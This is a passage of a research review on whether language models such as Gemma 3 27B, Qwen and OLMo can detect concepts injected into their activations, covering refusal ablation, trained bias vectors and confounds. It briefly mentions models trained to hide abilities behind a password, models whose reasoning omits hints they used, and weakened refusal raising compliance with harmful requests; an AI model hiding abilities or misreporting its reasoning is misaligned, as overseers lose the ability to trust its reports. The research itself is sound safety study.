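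This explanation is far from complete. Across concepts, the top gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. Other gates presumably explain some of the rest, but copying all 200 still produces fewer detections than a real injection.

It is also unclear whether these gates are related to the late fall in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detection signal. *Latent Introspection* calls them a plausible counterpart but doesn't test the idea. The depths don't match especially well. Gemma's most important gate is in layer 45, about 73% of the way through the model, which is roughly where Qwen's signal first appears. Qwen loses the signal in the last 5% of its layers. Gemma has gates as late as layer 61, so the two effects could overlap, but Qwen may also lose the signal in some other way.

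### Why the default "No" isn't refusal

The gates don't seem to be part of the machinery for refusing requests. Refusal ablation makes Gemma report far more injections, but the top gates still show the same upside-down V, and the MLP in layer 45 still has the largest effect on detection. The texts that activate the gates include a seller's answer about whether photos will have a watermark and, for one gate, phrases like "look no further" and "to no avail". These features seem to respond to the word "no" and to negative answers generally, not to requests that a model has learned to refuse.

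The geometry of the concept vectors supports this, because their main axis is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (a cosine of −0.09). That axis is almost identical to the direction that separates easily detected concepts from poorly detected ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied the logit lens to this second direction and found that one end favours tokens like "facts" and "knowledge", and the other "confused" and "ambiguous". Gemma detects concrete, distinctive concepts like garlic and scorpions well and abstract ones like irony and karma badly, a difference that has little to do with whether a request is harmful.

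Refusal may still be related to something else that affects detection, because this direction is only part of what makes a concept detectable. When the researchers took the vectors of easily detected concepts and replaced only their component along this direction with that of a poorly detected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%. A single direction also can't explain why Gemma sometimes detects both of two opposite injections. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors and then its reverse, and Gemma detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

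Gemma therefore seems to have at least two obstacles to answering "yes": a default "No" that the injection must overcome, and something linked to refusal that makes reports even rarer. How the second obstacle works is unknown. After refusal ablation, some evidence carriers are less closely related to detection. The researchers suggest that the ablation may open other routes for the evidence, which would mean that it does more than remove a filter at the end.

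### What does absence look like?

The Gemma base model answers "yes" on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, so its answers don't depend on the injection. Both rates are close to the 50% injection rate stated in the prompt, and are about what one would expect from a model that continues the dialogue plausibly without any information about which type of trial it is on.

The base model also seems to lack the circuit. Resetting individual layers has no meaningful effect on its answers, and the gates' upside-down V is weak or absent. The gate evidence is less certain because the researchers analysed the base model with transcoders trained on the post-trained version, and these may describe the base model less well. The layer test avoids this problem because it doesn't use transcoders.

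Even so, the conclusion that the base model lacks a detection signal is provisional. The researchers tested it with the dialogue written as plain text, and it may have treated the experiment as a story to continue. A forced choice between sentences, like Godet's, would be a fairer test of whether it has any usable information.

OLMo-3.1-32B allows a more detailed comparison because its developers release a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base version and the version after supervised fine-tuning both have high false-positive rates. After preference training with DPO, false positives fall to about zero while some correct detections remain. To see which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers then ran their own training with 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs, mostly starting from the version after supervised fine-tuning.

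| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with better and worse answers assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |

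The model must learn to prefer better answers to worse ones, and the labels for which is better must be right. Training on the better answers alone isn't enough. Another training method that contrasts the two worked about as well as DPO (+14.3), so the result doesn't depend on the details of DPO.

Several versions score below zero, so their answers depend on the injection, but they say "yes" less often when there is one. This may be because injections garble some answers, which then count as "no". The model may also have a real detection signal but use it in the wrong direction.

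The subject of the training pairs matters little. Pairs from any single area, such as code, maths or science, gave some improvement, and removing any one area left the effect in place. Safety pairs alone gave the smallest gain (+3.8 points), and multilingual pairs alone the largest (+14.9). If refusal training created the ability to detect injections, the safety pairs should have been among the most useful. It is still unclear why training on ordinary tasks helps a model detect injections.

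The gains are also modest. The researchers' DPO on Gemma's base model reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. Preference training can produce some detection, but most of Gemma's ability must come from parts of its post-training that the researchers couldn't reproduce.

### Post-training builds the ability and hides it

Lindsey's comparisons of Claude models had already suggested that post-training can both help and hinder detection, and the circuit in Gemma shows how this could happen. A base model that says "yes" regardless of the injection isn't reporting anything about its own states. Once post-training makes "No" the default answer, an injection can change the answer by overcoming that default, so a "yes" becomes informative. But the same default also makes the model answer "No" whenever the evidence is too weak to suppress the gates, as with "monuments".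 Some of the missed detections therefore result from the same default that keeps false alarms rare, and no change to the model could recover all of them without adding false alarms.

When researchers remove the part of the model linked to refusal, the model still answers "No" by default and still responds to injections. The base model lacks the trained reluctance, but it also lacks the default "No" that makes a "yes" informative, so it is a poor place to look for an ability that post-training may have hidden.

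## Does extra training reveal an ability or create one?

Post-training gives Gemma its default "No", and further training can weaken that default. After researchers trained several models directly on the injection test, some detected nearly every injection. But training on a test can teach the answers. Someone who replies in fluent Portuguese as soon as you tell them they may use it already knew the language, whereas someone who does so after a two-year course may have learned it there.

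### How much does each intervention give away?

The interventions differ in how much they tell the model about the task and how much learned information they can store.

| Intervention | Information about the injection test | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | A description, but no solved examples | Nothing |
| Refusal ablation | None | One direction removed in each layer |
| Preference pairs about inner states | That affirming inner states is better than denying them | A trained adapter |
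| Bias vector | The right answer to each of 8,000 trials | 5,376 numbers |
| Fine-tuning on injections | The right answer to many trials | An adapter with millions of numbers, or all the weights |

The order is only approximate. A prompt that includes the abstract of a successful injection study arguably gives away more than refusal ablation does. To tune the ablation for Gemma, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* searched for the best 14 weights, one for each group of layers. It tried 500 settings and scored each only on how harmful and coherent the model's answers to harmful requests were. The search used no injections, so it can't have taught the model what an injection looks like.

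A gain from an intervention like this is better evidence of an existing ability than a gain from training on thousands of solved examples. To detect injected concepts, a model needs some process that responds to an injection and influences the answer. If the intervention supplied almost none of that process, most of it must have been in the model already. The same conclusion doesn't follow after training on thousands of solved examples, because that training could have built the process.

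However, an intervention that carries little information can easily fail to reveal an existing ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew in advance which abilities the models had. According to a post about the paper, fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities best, prefilling and adding solved examples to the prompt worked moderately well, and activation steering didn't work. Fine-tuning is also the method among these that could most easily have created an ability.

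### Measuring what a model learned, in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs in training. The model sees the training examples one at a time. Before it learns from example i, the researchers record the probability p_i that it gives to the right answer and convert this to a cost in bits, −log₂ p_i. A right answer with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 99% costs about 0.01 bits. After training, they measure the final model's average cost on new examples, L_test. The *excess description length* (EDL) is the sum of the differences over all training examples:

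EDL = Σ (−log₂ p_i − L_test)

For example, suppose two models start by guessing on a yes-or-no task and are almost perfect after 1,000 examples. The first model guesses for 20 examples and then gets everything right, so its EDL is about 20 bits. The second improves steadily, with its loss per example falling from 1 bit to zero over the whole run, so its EDL is about 500 bits. Their accuracy before and after training is the same, but the second model had to learn much more. A model that memorises random labels has an EDL of about zero, because what it memorised doesn't help with new examples.

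When training elicits an existing ability, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start as the training set grows, because the model learns which of its abilities to use from the first few examples and little from later ones. When training teaches a new ability, they expect that EDL per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the task's parts. They also report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, finds that if the ability already exists, a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance.

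This gives one way to tell a revealed ability from a taught one, since revealing an ability should take very few examples. If training reveals an ability, the trained model should also rely largely on processes that the original model already had, and it should improve on other questions that call for the same ability. EDL can't check these last two criteria, because it measures how much better the model predicts and not how it does so. It also depends on the training method, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't rank refusal ablation or preference training.

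### A single vector that raises detection by 75 points

The bias vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is a list of 5,376 numbers added to the output of one MLP in Gemma 3 27B on every trial. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts, with ten injection trials and ten control trials each, for 8,000 samples in total. They varied the injection layer from 29 to 55 and the strength from 2 to 5. The target answer was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word", followed by the concept, on injection trials, and "No, I do not detect an injected thought." on control trials.

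They then tested the model on 100 concepts that it had not seen in training. The best results came from a vector at layer 29:

| Measure | Change with the bias vector |
|---|---|
| Detection | +74.7 percentage points |
| Detection with correct naming | +54.7 percentage points |
| Forced identification | +21.9 percentage points |
| False positives | None |

A gain of 74.7 points requires a starting rate of 25.3% or less, so the comparison uses injections that the default model detects less often than the 38.2% it reaches at its best setting. With the vector, it must detect at least 74.7%. Since there were no false positives, that rate implies a d′ of about 2.5 or more, even if the researchers ran only 100 control trials. The d′ after refusal ablation was 1.8, although the injections in the vector comparison were probably stronger. A lower criterion alone would poorly explain so many extra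 detections without any false positives.

The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about which trials contain an injection. That information has to come from how the rest of the network responds to the injection, and training left the rest of the network unchanged. This is the best reason to think the vector draws on something the model already had. It isn't conclusive, because adding a constant vector can still change how a network responds. For example, it could move a feature so close to its threshold that a small disturbance activates it. Training would favour a vector that did this, even if the original model never used the feature to detect anything.

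The paper gives two other reasons for calling the result elicitation. First, the pattern of results across injection layers stays broadly the same, which suggests that the vector amplifies existing components. Second, a vector at layer 29 also helps when the concept is injected at a later layer. The vector can't act on that injection directly, so it can only prepare the network to respond better to it. But the training included injections as late as layer 55, so it covered these cases.

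The first reason also conflicts somewhat with the paper's analysis of the circuit. Adding the vector suppresses the most important gate feature and makes features in layers 58 to 61 contribute more, including some that make no visible contribution without the vector. The researchers found this for all 28 concepts they examined and describe the vector as bypassing the gates. So the best layers for an injection can stay the same while the route from the injection to the answer changes.

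Another reason for doubt is that the model was trained on the same question and form of correct reply that the test uses, although the 100 concepts are new. Donoway and colleagues warn that models quickly learn the format of an answer, which can look like a gain in ability. When Gemma detects a concept without this training, it often writes several excited phrases before naming it, while the trained model has learned to name it immediately. This might explain part of the gain in forced identification, where the "yes" is already written.

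The vector also contains a general push towards "yes", which the logit lens shows most clearly in layers 33 to 36. A rise in false positives would have made this a serious problem, but there was none. The push may therefore simply offset part of Gemma's default "No", so that weaker evidence is enough for a report. That would count as revealing an ability if the evidence was already there.

The vector's small size also suggests that training revealed an existing ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. The bias vector has 5,376 parameters, and training that many is often enough to bring out an existing skill.

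The bias vector may also be large enough to teach a simple ability. The yes-or-no labels contain up to 8,000 bits, and the concept names up to about 35,000 more (4,000 injection trials × log₂ 400). Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters that teach a new ability can absorb at least about 1 bit per trained parameter before they fall behind full fine-tuning. At that rate, the bias vector could absorb over 5,000 bits, far more than the 500 bits of the slow learner in the example above. The number of bits it did absorb is unknown.

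### The same vector makes other self-reports worse

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested whether the vector improves other kinds of self-report. In one test, the researchers sometimes wrote part of the model's side of the conversation, then checked whether the model could tell this prefilled text from its own. In another, they gave the model questions with hints and, when a hint changed its answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

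| Test | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises prefilled text | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Wrongly disowns its own text | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Admits using a hint, MMLU | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Admits using a hint, GPQA-Diamond | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Complies fully with jailbreak attempts | 40.2% | 42.6% |

The rate of admitting hints fell by 16 and 25 percentage points. In the prefill test, the model became more likely to claim any text as its own, but this explains only part of the decline. Sensitivity (d′) also fell, from 1.24 to 0.88, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. The vector had little effect on how well the model spotted hallucinations in other texts, with changes between +0.9 and −3.0 points on three tasks.

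If the vector had unlocked a general ability to report on internal states, the other self-reports should have improved, or at least not become much worse. It seems to bring out a narrow ability, perhaps limited to noticing injected concepts when someone asks about them. The paper reaches a similar conclusion and says that better self-knowledge in general would probably need broader training.

The declines may have little to do with self-knowledge. The training answers were short and confident, and with the vector, the model's answers on these tests became about half as long. Shorter reasoning leaves less room to mention a hint. The paper describes this style as a likely cause of the declines. Training a second vector on equally short answers to unrelated questions could test this. If that vector caused the same declines, they would come from the style rather than from training the model to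 detect injections.

### From near-complete failure to reliable detection

*Steering Awareness* trained adapters on labelled injections, mixed with ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' other skills. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt. Two versions of the study report quite different results for models with 7 billion parameters:

| | Earlier version, DeepSeek 7B | Later version, DeepSeek 7B | Later version, Qwen 2.5 7B |
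|---|---|---|---|
| Training concepts | 40 | 500 | 500 |
| Held-out concepts | 20 | 121 | 121 |
| Detection before training | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Detection after training | 95% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Correct naming after training | 85% | 38.9% | 71.4% |
| False positives after training | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 95% in the earlier version comes from a small sample, 19 of 20 concepts at the best strength. The later version also used a different range of strengths, so it isn't clear why DeepSeek 7B did so much worse. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the seven models in the later version, went from 7.9% to 95.5% detection and named 71.2% of the concepts.

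This looks more like teaching than the bias vector does. In the later version, an eighth of the training examples contained random noise of the same size as a concept vector, and the trained Gemma 2 9B correctly rejects such noise 94% of the time. The model had to learn to report some disturbances of its activations and ignore others, because the original model had no information about which to report.

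The trained detector is also specific to one kind of vector. The researchers calculated concept vectors by other methods and rescaled them to the size of the training vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected between 64% and 96% of the new vectors when they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% when the cosine was below 0.3. A model that had learned to express a general sense that something was wrong should have done better on the unfamiliar vectors.

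The training also had large side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics. With the adapter at half strength, the model scored 78.1% on the mathematics test but detected only 43% of injections. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the training raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. Some of the gain in detection may therefore come from weaker refusal, as it does after refusal ablation.

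*Steering Awareness* argues that fine-tuning "retargets a pre-existing computation". In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by different concept vectors turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the layers. A simple formula predicts the change at the last layer from the original vector, and works almost as well in the untrained model (average cosine of 0.79 for new concepts, against 0.83 after training). But the changes it predicts for the untrained model don't trigger a detection in the trained one.

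Before the extra training, the model already carried the disturbance through its layers in a regular way, and training seems to have changed where the disturbance ended up. Whether this counts as revealing an ability depends on what the ability includes. The original model had the information, but these results don't show that it treated the disturbance as a sign of an injection.

### Does the trained skill carry over to related questions?

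If training uncovers a model's general access to its own states, the benefit should extend beyond the question used in training. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained one adapter to detect injections and another to detect and name them. Their prompts varied a good deal, and some asked for arbitrary code words, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none. A model can't get such questions right just by saying "yes" more often.

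Both trained models detected every injection of 50 new concepts, with no false positives, even though the injections were weak (strength 1) and affected only the prompt. The second model also named 84.6% of the injected concepts. Untrained Gemma, when instructed to answer briefly, was correct on 37.2% of injection trials and 24.6% of control trials, though some of these errors may be failures to follow the required format.

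The detection-trained model named only 2.6% of the injected concepts, hardly better than the untrained model's 0%. When asked only whether there was an injection, it was right on every control trial. But when asked to name the concept or say that there was none, it correctly answered "none" on only 50.6% of them. Its skill at detection seems to depend heavily on the form of the question, although confusion about the answer format could again be part of the reason.

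Thompson and colleagues also asked about properties of the injected concept, such as whether it was living or nonliving, and told the models not to name it. The trained models did no better than the untrained one. With "popes" injected, the model trained on naming answered "Popes". It may have learned to turn a vector into a word without being able to use the concept in any other way. But this test covered only six concepts per question, and the researchers judged the answers informally. A larger test measured whether the models could think about a word on request while copying a sentence. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference.

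They conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with a model's representation of itself. The lack of transfer is evidence that the training didn't uncover a broad ability. It is weaker evidence against a narrow one, because training that only strengthens the link between an existing signal and one kind of answer probably wouldn't help with opposites or categories.

They also found a problem with treating small interventions as better evidence. Models with smaller adapters were generally more likely to answer "yes" wrongly to unrelated questions while a concept was injected. A general tendency to say "yes" during an injection is simpler than answering only the relevant question correctly, so it probably takes fewer trained parameters. A gain from a small intervention still shows that the model had something to build on, but that could be a crude reaction to any disturbance.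 The bias vector is far smaller than any of these adapters, so it would be worth testing the same way.

### Would a model without the ability learn as quickly?

Thompson and colleagues' detection training converged in less than one pass through the data, even with their smallest adapter. They take this speed as support for an existing ability, and it does fit the pattern that Donoway and colleagues describe. But a model may also learn quickly because the task is easy. *Steering Awareness* shows that if activations vary between prompts in a bell-curve pattern, a simple weighted sum of the activations is the best possible detector of a given vector v. How well it can work depends on

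α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the injection strength and Σ describes how the activations normally vary. An injection is easy to detect if it is strong, or if it points in a direction in which the activations rarely vary. Training might build a detector like this from relatively few examples, in a model that had never detected an injection before.

Gemma's base version could help separate the two explanations, because it apparently can't distinguish injection trials from control trials. Researchers could train the same kind of bias vector in the base and post-trained versions on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled trials, and calculate the EDL each time. They would need to score only the "yes" or "no", so that learning the format doesn't count. They would also need to repeat the training with shuffled labels to check that the EDL falls to about zero. If the post-trained version needed ten examples and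 the base version thousands, the ease of the task couldn't explain the difference. If both learned equally fast, the speed would no longer be evidence that the post-trained version had the ability beforehand.

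## Could the extra detections come from something other than introspection?

Whether training reveals an ability or creates one matters only if the model's "yes" reflects introspection. An injection changes thousands of numbers inside the network, and some of those changes might make "yes" more likely without the model detecting anything about its own state. A low false-positive rate can't rule this out, because control trials have no injection and so don't show its side effects.

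### Does an injection push the model towards "yes"?

Some concept vectors might point partly in a direction that favours affirmative answers. The model would then appear to detect those concepts and miss the rest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this in Gemma 3 27B by splitting each concept vector into two parts, a component along the direction that best separates easily detected concepts from poorly detected ones, and the remainder. Swapping either part between the two groups made the easily detected concepts harder to detect. For the poorly detected concepts, detection rose from 8.8% to 34.2% when only the component was swapped, and to 32.8% when only the remainder was. A single direction may therefore contribute to detection, but it can't be the whole explanation.

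Gemma sometimes detects both the difference between two concepts' vectors and its reverse (in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones). If the vectors simply pushed Gemma towards "yes" along a single line, opposite vectors should have opposite effects, so this explanation is ruled out for those pairs. The test doesn't rule out an effect that doesn't depend on which way the disturbance points.

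### Does it only make the model less sure of "no"?

An injection could produce extra detections by making a model less confident in all its answers. Models normally answer the question about injected thoughts with a firm "no", so a loss of confidence could make "yes" more likely even if they had noticed nothing. Godet raised this worry in another post, *Introspection or confusion?*. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, he found that an injection shifted Mistral-22B's preference between "yes" and "no" about as much for the injection question as for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?".

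Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* compared the injection question with factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" in 14 open models, using 50 concepts, seven injection depths and five strengths. It measured the change in the log-odds of "yes", where log-odds of zero mean that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The average change was practically the same for both kinds of question (a difference of 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but individual models showed large differences in both directions. In Qwen-1.7B, the shift towards "yes" was 4.14 larger for the injection question, while in Qwen-32B it was 2.83 larger for the factual questions.

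A question's starting point predicted much of its movement. The more firmly a model answered before the injection, the further the injection moved it back towards zero. To see what this does to the answers, suppose an injection simply halved the log-odds on every question (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −10 → −5 | 0.005% → 0.7% |
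| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −3 → −1.5 | 4.7% → 18.2% |

The factual question moves further on the log-odds scale, but someone counting answers would notice a change only in the injection question. So Lindsey's check, which found that injections did not make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, could miss a loss of confidence. Sridharan's average has a weakness too, because if factual questions start further from zero, they have further to move, and this can cancel a real extra effect on the injection question. A fair comparison needs control questions that start at about the same probability of "yes" as the injection question.

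Sridharan also reversed the questions, asking the models whether the trial was a control trial and testing them on obvious truths, such as that the Earth is round. A push towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answers about facts, while a loss of confidence would weaken them. In Qwen-8B and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answers moved strongly towards "no", which fits a loss of confidence. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes", and some other models gave equally awkward results. Sridharan calls this test noisy and thinks that mentioning a control trial may have confused some of the models.

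### Control questions, random noise and the 50% limit

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied to Sridharan that the steering stayed on while these models answered, which adds a lot of noise to the scores. In *Latent Introspection*, the steering ends before the model reads the question. That study put 34 control questions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Control questions | Number | Largest shift in "yes" after an injection |
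|---|---|---|
| The answer is clearly "yes" or clearly "no" | 24 | Less than 0.2 percentage points |
| No clear answer ("Does pineapple belong on pizza?") | 6 | 8.0 points |
| The answer is "no", but the model is often wrong ("Do snakes have eyelids?") | 4 | 25.8 points |

The figures in this paragraph are for the accurate description of the experiment. With the explanatory document, answers to the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than for any of the controls. With several other documents, answers shifted more for the confusing questions than for the injection question. An injection therefore has some effect on answers that have nothing to do with introspection, at least when the model is already unsure.

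The tiny shift on clear questions is weaker evidence against a general bias toward "yes" than it seems. The 39.1-point increase amounts to multiplying the odds of "yes" by about 80. If the model gives "yes" a probability below roughly 1 in 40,000 when asked whether penguins live at the North Pole, the same multiplication adds less than 0.2 points. Questions where the model is unsure test for this bias better, but there are only ten of them.

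In the same study, the researchers injected a vector for the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a version that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 2.0 points on the injection questions, but by 16.6 points on control questions without a clear answer. The researchers don't count this as detection, though they might have without the controls.

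Another control replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Across 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. So the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Noise is a fairly weak control, though, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers, whereas a concept vector changes something the network uses.

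Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, a version of their study under another title, asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injection trials for each. Of the 18 questions that Qwen answered "no" without an injection, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" got more than 3% "yes" answers with one. Its rate was 22.7%, which may be related to Qwen's frequent reports of apples. The two questions that Qwen had answered "yes" got 54.0% and 51.5% "yes" answers with an injection, about what we would expect if Qwen had lost all confidence in its answers. But the researchers asked each of these two questions only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been about equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" even then.

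The detection rate is probably the best evidence that the extra detections don't come merely from a loss of confidence. A model with no preference between "yes" and "no" says "yes" half the time, so uncertainty alone can't push the rate above 50%. Gemma exceeds this limit after refusal ablation (63.8%) and with the trained bias vector (at least 74.7%), and the default model exceeds it for the concepts it detects best. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the balanced accuracy of 84% with the vague question and filler text means the probability of "yes" on injection trials is at least 68%.

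A loss of confidence in "no" could still explain some of these detections, and more of them when something else has already weakened the "no". This is a serious possibility in Gemma, where injections work mainly by suppressing the gate features that promote "No". If injections also suppress these gates during unrelated questions, such as one about penguins, then the circuit lowers confidence in "no" generally. Measuring the top gate's activity during unrelated questions, with and without an injection, would test this.

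### A correct report that bypasses the state

A report can be correct and depend on the injection without depending on the state it describes. Suppose a researcher injects a "sadness" vector and asks the model how it feels. The vector makes the word "sad" more likely, and the model writes that it feels sad. The injection may also have produced some internal state worth calling sadness, but the answer would have been the same without it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains this problem, which Morris and Plunkett (2025) call *causal bypassing*. The intervention causes both the state and the report, but it doesn't cause the report by way of the state.

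Changing the injected concept doesn't show whether the model's report comes from introspection. Replacing "sadness" with "joy" changes both the model's state and its report, just as it would if the model were reading its state.

Causal bypassing could easily explain how a model names an injected concept, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely. It explains detection much less easily, because the bread vector represents bread, not the fact that something was injected, and so has no obvious direct path to "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

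The shuffled list in *Latent Introspection* also partly protects the naming test against bias, because a tendency to write "bread" doesn't help the model choose the right number. But a remaining trace of the concept could still make the matching item stand out.

An indirect bypass also remains possible for detection. The injection could reduce the model's confidence, and the loss of confidence could produce the "yes". Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would reliably detect strong injections, but it would not count as self-monitoring. To test whether a model works like this, they suggest including trials that have unusually large activations but no injection, and trials that have an injection but activations of ordinary size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports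 ruling out vector length as the explanation for which concepts Gemma detects.

### Does the conversation merely look odd?

A model with a bread vector switched on gives a higher probability to text about bread, but neither the conversation about the experiment nor the scripted "Ok" attributed to the model is about bread. This mismatch might let the model infer from the text that someone has tampered with it, without direct access to its activations. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and tested it in two ways.

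In their third-person test, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher asks a fictional model about injected thoughts. The transcript stops before the fictional model answers, when that model has said only "Ok". The researchers inject a concept into the real model and ask it whether the fictional one has had a thought injected. The real model has no evidence either way, but the transcript contains the same mismatch as before. If mismatch explains detection, the model should say "yes" equally often in both versions.

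Without an injection, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B never said "yes" in either version. With one, they often said "yes" about the fictional model, so an injection can clearly produce an unfounded claim of this kind. They usually said "yes" more often about themselves, but the difference depended on the layer:

| | Largest first-person advantage | Where the injected concept is named correctly most often |
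|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 51 percentage points, layer 25 | Layer 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15 points, layer 40 | Layer 30 |

With late injections, Qwen's detection rate for the fictional model was close to its first-person rate and exceeded it at the highest injection strengths. Mismatch could explain most or all of the detections after late injections, but it explains far fewer of those after early injections.

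The models named the concept correctly most often at the layers where they were also most likely to say "yes" about the fictional model. Lindsey's scoring requires both detection and naming, so if Claude resembles these models, picking the layer with the most successes would favour one where inference from the text plays a large part. His best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, while the largest first-person advantage in Qwen was about a quarter to a third of the way through.

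The first-person advantage is not a direct measure of introspection. The two prompts differ in length and format, and the model may partly answer the question about the fictional model by reporting on itself. It may also be less willing to claim that another model has a strange mental state than to claim that it has one itself.

The priming test, in which the concept's name replaces the scripted "Ok", addresses modesty. If a bread vector is injected, the reply "bread" fits the injected concept better than "Ok" did, so the mismatch explanation predicts fewer detections. Without an injection, the reply is out of place, so the explanation predicts false positives. Neither happened in the first-person version. In the third-person version, models without an injection did claim that the fictional model had been tampered with, and an injection could make this claim less common. Models seem to rely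 on odd text when they judge another model, but much less when they judge themselves.

### Something is there, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models have some direct access to an injection but little access to its content. Their main evidence is the models' wrong guesses. If a model could sense roughly what was injected, its mistakes should resemble the right answer, as "cake" resembles "bread". Instead, Qwen mostly guessed "apple", and its other wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply told to name a word.

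The timing is consistent with this explanation. In Qwen, the claim of detection is often clear from the first token, and wrong guesses such as "apple" follow after about 12 words. Correct names take longer, about 15 words with an injection at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. The steering vector stays active during those words, so it has more time to push the right concept into the text.

If the model names the injected concept because steering continues while it answers, switching the steering off before the answer should hurt naming more than detection. When the researchers tried this in Qwen, detection barely changed. The concept appeared in the answers much less often when it was injected at layer 50 or later, but injections at layers 20 to 40 showed no significant difference, so continued steering can't account for every correct name.

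Sridharan tested access to content more directly, by asking about a particular concept. If the prompt mentions "oceans", the experimenter injects either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation, but it seems better evidence that they can't tell which concept was injected. A model that detects only that something is wrong would say "yes" in both cases, since a thought about masquerades is still an injected thought.

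*Latent Introspection* argues that its model must have some information about content, because detecting an anomaly wouldn't help it choose between nine concepts. But the researchers concede that two separate processes could produce their results, one that registers an anomaly and another in which the concept persists.

Detection without content still counts as introspection on the permissive definition, because the model correctly reports that something is unusual and the unusual state causes the report. But such a report is much less useful, because an auditor can't tell from it whether the unusual state involves an apple or a hidden goal.

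### Can a model tell an injection from an instruction?

Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect injections in particular or any unusual situation. Lindsey's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because its only unusual trials are the ones with an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call *gaslight*. They leave the activations unchanged but open the prompt with about twenty lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" the concept and "Everything revolves around" it, followed by the usual explanation of injected thoughts.

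When the models could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", they often called these trials injections. The results for Gemma 3 27B are striking:

| What the researchers did | Gemma claims an injection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% |
| Told the model to obsess about a concept | 48.5% |

By the usual measures, Gemma shows modest detection without false positives. The added condition shows that words alone can produce more than four times as many claims as an injection. It may be slightly unfair to count these claims as errors, because the researcher did put a thought into the model's "mind" by telling it to think of nothing else, and the two available answers give the model no better way to report that.

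The researchers therefore offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the test with two answers, but neither could now reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. With the wording for which the paper prints Llama's exact figures, it answered as follows (the rows don't all add up to 100% because of rounding and a few invalid answers):

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
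|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Told the model to obsess about a concept | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

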